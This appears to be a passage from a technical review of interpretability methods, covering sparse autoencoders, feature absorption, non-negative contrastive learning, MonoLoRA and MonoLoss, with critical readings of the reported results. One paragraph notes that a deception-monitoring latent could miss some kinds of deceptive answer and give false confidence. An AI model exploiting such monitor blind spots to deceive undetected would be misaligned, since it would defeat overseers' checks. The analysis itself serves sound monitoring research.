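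Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple model in which one concept appears only together with another. They also found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Changing the width or sparsity didn't eliminate it. More training data doesn't reliably help either, since Ghosh and colleagues often found less absorption in SAEs trained on smaller samples than in their reference SAE, which was trained on 500 million tokens.

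If the training objective rewards absorption, a second run will tend to make the same kind of mistake, so a latent that reappears in every run may still miss some of the cases it seems to cover. For a developer monitoring a model for deception, a latent that responds to most deceptive answers but misses one kind could be worse than none, because it would give false confidence.

NCL may have a related problem with general concepts. If its hidden classes are breeds of dog, the ideal solution has no dimension for "dog" in general, and a user would have to add up the dimensions for all the breeds. But this is less misleading than a "dog" latent that doesn't respond to poodles.

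### Removing latents from the computation

The experiment with "short" suggests a more direct test of whether a network uses a latent, in which researchers predict what the latent should do, remove it and check the result. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, make the prediction from the network's weights, without looking at the texts that activate the latent. They compare the latent's decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. One latent in Gemma-2-9B, for example, raises the scores of "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

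On average, about a quarter of the latents in the two Gemma models they studied had a coherent list of tokens like this. Liu and Deng set such latents to zero in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the text that activated it most. For comparison, they removed other latents that were active at the same position and matched in size. Removing the selected latent changed the predicted token's score more than removing its match in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the selected latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

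Other latents affect which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Liu and Deng again picked these latents from the weights alone. Removing them changed attention far more than removing matched latents did, with median ratios from 43 to over 2,000. A description based only on the texts that activate these latents could miss this role.

These experiments are good evidence that latents can have specific, predictable effects, at least on the texts that activate them most strongly. They don't establish that the network itself computes with those latents. Liu and Deng chose the first group because its directions point towards certain output tokens, so removing any direction with the same alignment should have a similar effect. The partly random SAEs from Korznikov and colleagues were also as good as ordinary ones for changing one attribute of the model's knowledge, so several different sets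 of directions can be useful for intervening in one network.

Experimenters can intervene more simply on the constrained parts of a network because they can switch those parts off directly, without first approximating the activations. The circuit tests on weight-sparse models do this, although a part may have other roles besides the one it plays in those tests.

### Would a second pretraining run find the same features?

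The seed experiments described above all concern SAEs. Two networks trained with NCL could score equally well on accuracy, sparsity and semantic consistency while having quite different features, so NCL's results on those measures don't show whether a second network would have the same dimensions.

NCL's uniqueness theorem is a reason to expect some agreement between runs, but it covers only optimal solutions and networks with one output dimension per hidden class. With a spare dimension, either (0.71, 0, 0) or (0.5, 0.5, 0) could represent a cat, with cars using only the third dimension, because the inner product between two cats is 0.5 either way. One run could therefore have one cat dimension and one dead dimension, while another had two cat dimensions. Every active dimension would be monosemantic in both runs, but the features wouldn't match one to one. Training may also fail to reach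 an optimal solution, and the starting weights may affect which dimensions end up dead.

A test would be straightforward with a small architecture such as ResNet-18. Experimenters could train several NCL networks from different seeds, show them the same photographs and pair the dimensions whose activations correlate most strongly. To compare the two strategies fairly, they would also have to train several ordinary networks and fit an SAE to each. Training two SAEs on the same frozen network is an easier test to pass, because only the SAE's starting weights change.

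Disagreement between runs would also mean something different for each strategy. If two SAEs trained on one network learn different features, at least one set is incomplete, or neither is unique. If the dimensions of two NCL networks represent different features, both sets can be accurate, because each belongs to its own network, but researchers would have to interpret the features again whenever they retrain.

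## Can the two strategies be combined, or a constraint be added after pretraining?

Developers who already have a network can add a constraint while fine-tuning it, instead of pretraining it again or leaving it frozen. They can also combine the two strategies by pretraining a network with a constraint and then training an SAE on it. A third option is to change the SAE's objective so that training directly rewards monosemantic latents. Each method avoids some drawbacks of the two main strategies but keeps others.

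### Non-negative fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune a network to classify images usually minimise the average of the cross-entropy loss:

−log [ exp(f(x)·w_y) ÷ Σ_c exp(f(x)·w_c) ]

Here f(x) is the image's vector, w_c is a vector of learned weights for class c, and y is the correct class. The formula is a version of InfoNCE in which the image and its class form the positive pair and the other classes serve as negatives. Wang and colleagues, who introduced NCL, therefore made the same change to this loss. Their *non-negative cross-entropy* loss applies a ReLU to both the image's vector and the class vectors.

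They tested it with ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100. Accuracies, in per cent, were:

| | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 76.1 | 78.6 |
| Non-negative loss | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| Ordinary loss, with projector | 78.4 | 81.1 |
| Non-negative loss, with projector | 79.2 | 82.0 |

In fine-tuning, the non-negative constraint alone added 1.6 points without a projector and 0.9 with one. Wang and colleagues cite a gain of 3.4 points, but they compare the non-negative loss with a projector to the ordinary loss without one, and the projector alone added 2.5. In a separate experiment, they applied the constraint only in pretraining, which raised accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning from 77.3% to 79.2%, so the constraint seems to help about as much at either stage.

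The ReLU on the image's vector may have no effect here. A standard ResNet-18 backbone ends with a ReLU followed by averaging, so its output is never negative. Unless Wang and colleagues changed the architecture, the gain without a projector must come from the constraint on the class vectors.

Zhang and colleagues later used a version that constrains only the image's vector, which puts less pressure on the network to separate its features. Suppose an image of one class has the vector (1, 0) and an image of another has (1, 1), so both activate the first dimension. Weights of (1, −2) for the first class still separate them, with scores of 1 and −1. If weights can't be negative, the second image's score can't fall below the first's, so reducing the loss depends more on giving the classes different dimensions.

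Zhang and colleagues took networks with ordinary contrastive pretraining and fine-tuned them on 10%, 20%, 50% or all of the ImageNet-100 training set. The non-negative loss gave lower accuracy on the training images but higher accuracy on new ones, and its advantage grew as the training set shrank, reaching 3.9 points with 10% of the data. That 10% is still about 130 images per class, a lot for what they call few-shot learning. When they fine-tuned on noisy labels instead, the gain rose with the noise rate, to as much as 11.9 points.

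Lower training accuracy with higher accuracy on new images means less overfitting. Many techniques reduce overfitting without making features monosemantic, but the experiment compares only the two losses. Zhang and colleagues say that the non-negative loss "maintains" monosemanticity, but the networks they started from had little of it. They report only accuracy for these tests, which doesn't establish that the fine-tuned features were more monosemantic.

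Non-negative fine-tuning avoids a second pretraining run but keeps the pretraining strategy's other main drawback, since the readable features belong to a new network.

### MonoLoRA

Large language models are expensive to fine-tune in full, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

y = W₀x + ABx

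If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the inner width is 8, the add-on has about 66,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Zhang and colleagues' variant, MonoLoRA, puts ReLUs inside the add-on:

y = W₀x + ReLU(A ReLU(B ReLU(x)))

The outer ReLU lets the add-on raise the numbers in W₀x but never lower them. The sum y can still be negative, so the ReLU constrains only the change to the model, not its features, and nothing forces the model's own neurons to become monosemantic.

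Zhang and colleagues tested whether MonoLoRA protects a model's safety training, which fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, and on Dolly, a set of instructions with answers. Two other models, ShieldGemma and a BeaverTails classifier, then rated how harmful its replies were. Lower harm scores are better, and higher task scores are better:

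| | ShieldGemma | BeaverTails | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, before fine-tuning | 4.83 | 20.90 | 88.65 |
| SST-2, LoRA | 7.90 | 20.60 | 92.78 |
| SST-2, MonoLoRA | 3.53 | 20.00 | 94.84 |
| Dolly, before fine-tuning | 4.83 | 20.90 | 10.21 |
| Dolly, LoRA | 6.12 | 23.80 | 14.08 |
| Dolly, MonoLoRA | 6.04 | 22.60 | 14.48 |

On SST-2, MonoLoRA did better than LoRA on all three measures. The two judges' scores conflict on whether ordinary LoRA did any harm, since ShieldGemma's score rose by more than half while the BeaverTails score fell slightly. MonoLoRA also scored better than the original model, so it must have done more than preserve the original safety training.

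On Dolly, which is closer to how people use a chat model, LoRA raised the average ShieldGemma score by 1.29, and MonoLoRA reduced that increase by only 0.08. By the BeaverTails score, MonoLoRA reduced the increase by about 40%. The reported scores have no error margins, and Zhang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

The link to monosemanticity is even weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that 37 to 46% of the activations inside the add-on were zero, a much smaller share than in NCL's vectors. Even without training, a ReLU outputs zero 50% of the time if its inputs are positive and negative equally often. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether any part of the add-on responds to a single concept.

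MonoLoRA, like an SAE, takes little compute to train, but it changes the model's output and makes the model slower to run. Ordinary LoRA avoids the slowdown because developers can add the product AB to W₀ once, but MonoLoRA's ReLUs prevent this.

### When can an SAE recover the true concepts?

Elhage and colleagues' third way out of superposition was to train a model with less of it and then search for the features that remain. This makes sense only if superposition limits what an SAE can find. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, worked out when it does. (BayesNCL is a separate paper, whose first author is also called Cui.)

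They start from the toy model of superposition, in which a network compresses a vector x of non-negative concept values into a shorter vector h = Wx. The SAE sees only h and uses one matrix V to turn it into a code z and back:

z = σ(Vh), h′ = Vᵀz

The function σ is a ReLU or TopK. The question is whether an SAE trained only to make h′ match h will end up with z = x.

An SAE can recover the concepts exactly if they are extremely rare and it has at least as many latents as there are concepts. Almost every nonempty input then contains only one concept. If that is concept i, then h is a multiple of wᵢ, the column of W for that concept. Setting V = Wᵀ gives latent i the right value, provided wᵢ has length one, and gives every other latent j a score proportional to wᵢ·wⱼ. If none of those other scores is positive, a ReLU removes them, so the code is exactly x and the reconstruction is perfect.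 Cui and colleagues prove that this solution is unique when the numbers of latents and concepts are equal.

The proviso about positive scores limits the ReLU proof to at most twice as many concepts as dimensions, because in a space of d dimensions, at most 2d directions can avoid having positive inner products with one another. Superposition could allow far more concepts. TopK with K = 1 doesn't need the proviso, because a direction of length one always has a larger inner product with itself than with any other. The threshold in a JumpReLU SAE can also remove small positive overlaps. Cui and colleagues used both types of SAE in a simulation with 200 concepts in 20 dimensions. Each latent responded to fewer concepts when the concepts were rarer, when the SAE had a sparse activation function, and when it had more latents.

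An SAE can fail to recover concepts that occur together. In the earlier example of h = x₁ − x₂, if x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, then h = 0.3, and the SAE's two latents would be 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5. No SAE could do better from h alone, because x₁ = 0.3 with x₂ absent gives the same h. A pretraining constraint that kept the two concepts on separate dimensions would prevent this loss.

Cui and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary and sufficient, but they argue for necessity with counterexamples, which can show that recovery sometimes fails without a condition but not that it always fails. One counterexample also contains an arithmetic error, and its SAE does recover the concepts.

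### Giving monosemantic dimensions more weight

The same example shows why an SAE's training loss can be misleading. The values 0.3 and 0 rebuild h perfectly, so the loss is zero, even though both concepts are wrong by 0.5. In general, if e = x − z is the error in the concepts and V = Wᵀ, the SAE minimises the squared length of We rather than of e, so errors that cancel when W compresses them don't add to the loss.

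Cui and colleagues try to reduce this mismatch by weighting the dimensions of h:

loss = Σᵢ γᵢ² (hᵢ − h′ᵢ)²

They give monosemantic dimensions a larger weight γᵢ than polysemantic ones. For example, an error on a dimension that stores only x₁ counts more than an error on one that stores x₂ − x₃.

The theory gives only limited support for this. The mismatch would disappear for every possible error only if WᵀΓ²W were the identity matrix, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of weights. That can't happen when there are more concepts than dimensions. In the example above, the loss stays at zero whatever the weight. Weighting can make the SAE concentrate on dimensions that are already clean, but it can't recover concepts that have cancelled out.

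Cui and colleagues combined the two strategies to test the idea on images. They pretrained a ResNet-18 with NCL on ImageNet-100, then trained a TopK SAE on its features, with 16,384 latents, 16 of them active per image. They chose NCL because ordinary contrastive features are so polysemantic that it is hard to pick out dimensions to favour, while an NCL network has both monosemantic and polysemantic dimensions.

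Weighting the dimensions by their semantic consistency gave latents with higher semantic consistency. Cui and colleagues call the improvement notable but show it only in a chart, without exact numbers. The evaluation is also partly circular because it uses the same measure as the weights, and that measure requires class labels. They partly address these problems in a later version of the paper, where they report that the latents also improved when the weights came from each dimension's variance, which needs no labels.

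This experiment shows that weighting helps an SAE on an NCL network, but not that combining the strategies is better than using only one. Testing that would require comparing the SAE's latents with NCL's own dimensions and with the latents of an SAE of the same width on an ordinary network.

The weighting also works on ordinary frozen models. On Pythia-160M, variance weights raised the average score of automatically written explanations by 3.8 points, from a baseline between 72 and 80% depending on the layer. All 12 layers improved, by 0.8 to 6.9 points. With a milder weighting, the average gain was only 1.4 points and two layers got slightly worse. But variance is a crude guide to monosemanticity, because doubling a dimension's scale quadruples its variance without changing what it responds to. The gains may therefore have a different cause from the one in the theory.

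Using a weighted SAE on an ordinary model has the usual drawbacks of post-hoc methods and hardly any others. Using one on an NCL network adds the drawbacks of changing pretraining, including the need to pretrain again if the model has already been trained without NCL.

### Training on a monosemanticity score

Sparsity and non-negativity encourage monosemantic features only indirectly. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a measure of monosemanticity to the training objective. The measure is Pach and colleagues' MonoSemanticity score, a weighted average of the similarity between pairs of images.

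The obstacle was computing time. A set of 65,536 images has more than two billion pairs. But the sums over pairs can be rewritten as sums over single images. Let aₙ be the latent's rescaled activation on image n, and hₙ the image's vector in the network that judges similarity, scaled to length one. Then

score = ( ‖Σ aₙhₙ‖² − Σ aₙ² ) ÷ ( (Σ aₙ)² − Σ aₙ² )

This works because squaring a sum produces every pairwise product twice, plus each term's square, which the formula subtracts. Suppose two identical images with vector (1, 0) each have activation 1, and a third image with vector (0, 1) has activation 0.5. The activations add up to 2.5, whose square is 6.25, and the squared activations add up to 2.25. The weighted vectors add up to (2, 0.5), whose squared length is 4.25. The score is (4.25 − 2.25) ÷ (6.25 − 2.25) = 0.5. Calculating the score from the three pairs directly gives the same answer.

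For the 65,536 images, the calculation took 1.2 seconds instead of 25 minutes. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues could therefore compute the score for every batch of 2,048 images during training. MonoLoss is one minus the average score of the active latents, and they add it to the usual loss with an adjustable weight. In one setting, this lengthened an SAE's training by 4%.

A latent gets a score only if at least two images in the batch activate it. A latent that responds to one image in 10,000 will rarely be activated twice in a batch of 2,048, so MonoLoss has little direct influence on latents for rare concepts.

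### What MonoLoss does to SAEs

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained four types of SAE, each with 8,192 latents, on three frozen image networks. With BatchTopK SAEs, the results were:

| Frozen network | Variation explained | MonoSemanticity score | Class purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.786 → 0.781 | 0.361 → 0.514 | 0.144 → 0.462 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.759 → 0.756 | 0.445 → 0.554 | 0.233 → 0.326 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.678 → 0.645 | 0.137 → 0.424 | 0.152 → 0.723 |

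The first two columns of results come from Open Images and the last from ImageNet. Class purity, another name for semantic consistency, rose for all 12 combinations of network and SAE, but it stayed below 0.08 for SAEs with a plain ReLU and sparsity penalty.

Training optimized for the MonoSemanticity score, so a higher score is expected. Class purity is a better check because the loss doesn't use labels. However, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues average purity over active latents only, so it can also rise if the least pure latents stop activating. With the strongest weighting they tried on SigLIP2, nearly 40% of latents dropped to a score of zero. The SigLIP2 results in the table used milder weights.

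The example images suggest that MonoLoss changes what latents respond to at weaker activations, where ordinary latents are often least reliable. Without MonoLoss, one latent responded most strongly to polar bears and ice, but its weaker activations included sports and food. With MonoLoss, the same latent responded mostly to bears at every activation level.

Training on a score also builds the score's biases into the features. MonoLoss may therefore push an SAE away from readable concepts, such as grass, that appear in images the judging network rates as dissimilar. The examples are consistent with this, but there are too few to be sure. Several latents from the ordinary SAEs respond to settings, such as operating rooms, construction sites and brick buildings, while many of the MonoLoss latents respond to kinds of animal, including two for cats and two for jellyfish.

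Used this way, MonoLoss still has the drawbacks of the post-hoc strategy, including the need for a separate SAE at each layer. It also usually makes reconstruction slightly worse and requires a second network to measure similarity.

### MonoLoss in fine-tuning

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also used MonoLoss to fine-tune ResNet-50 and CLIP. When they applied it to the network's last layer, the model overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high. They solved this by applying the loss to the output of a new linear layer added before the classifier. As with NCL's projector, the objective acts directly only on an extra layer.

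The MonoLoss paper reports accuracy gains of up to 0.6 points on ImageNet, but these come from the best of four weights for the loss. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy was 80.34% without MonoLoss, 80.93% with the largest weight, and slightly below the baseline with the other three. Across both networks and three datasets, 17 of the 24 results were above the baseline and seven were below, mostly by a few tenths of a point or less. The safest reading is that MonoLoss did not harm accuracy. The evidence that it made the fine-tuned features more monosemantic consists of example images. In one comparison of neurons at the same rank, the neuron from the ordinary network responded to 2,837 images, while the one from the MonoLoss network responded to 73 images that were similar to each other.

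MonoLoss added less than 1% to the fine-tuning time on ImageNet, but the fine-tuning itself took about 67 hours. It ran for 90 epochs of about 45 minutes each, and 90 epochs is a common length for training ResNet-50 from scratch. So this version still needs much of the compute that retraining would, and like non-negative fine-tuning, it produces a different network.

### SAEs with labelled concepts

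Another way to reward monosemanticity is to train the SAE to represent chosen concepts. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle et al., 2025), cited by Nasiri-Sarvi et al., does this for language models by adding a "condition loss" that ties chosen latents to labelled concepts. For example, a developer might reserve one latent for toxic text and penalise the SAE whenever that latent doesn't match the labels.

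This removes the need to search thousands of latents for the right one. It should also counteract feature absorption for the labelled concepts, because a latent would be penalized for staying inactive on an example of its concept.

Because the network stays frozen, the method needs little training compute, as other post-hoc methods do, but it also needs labelled data. Like a concept bottleneck model, it can't reveal concepts that nobody thought to label. A latent trained to match labels is also close to an ordinary classifier on the network's activations. It can detect toxic text accurately even if the network never uses the latent's direction, so researchers would still have to intervene on the latent to find out whether the network uses it.
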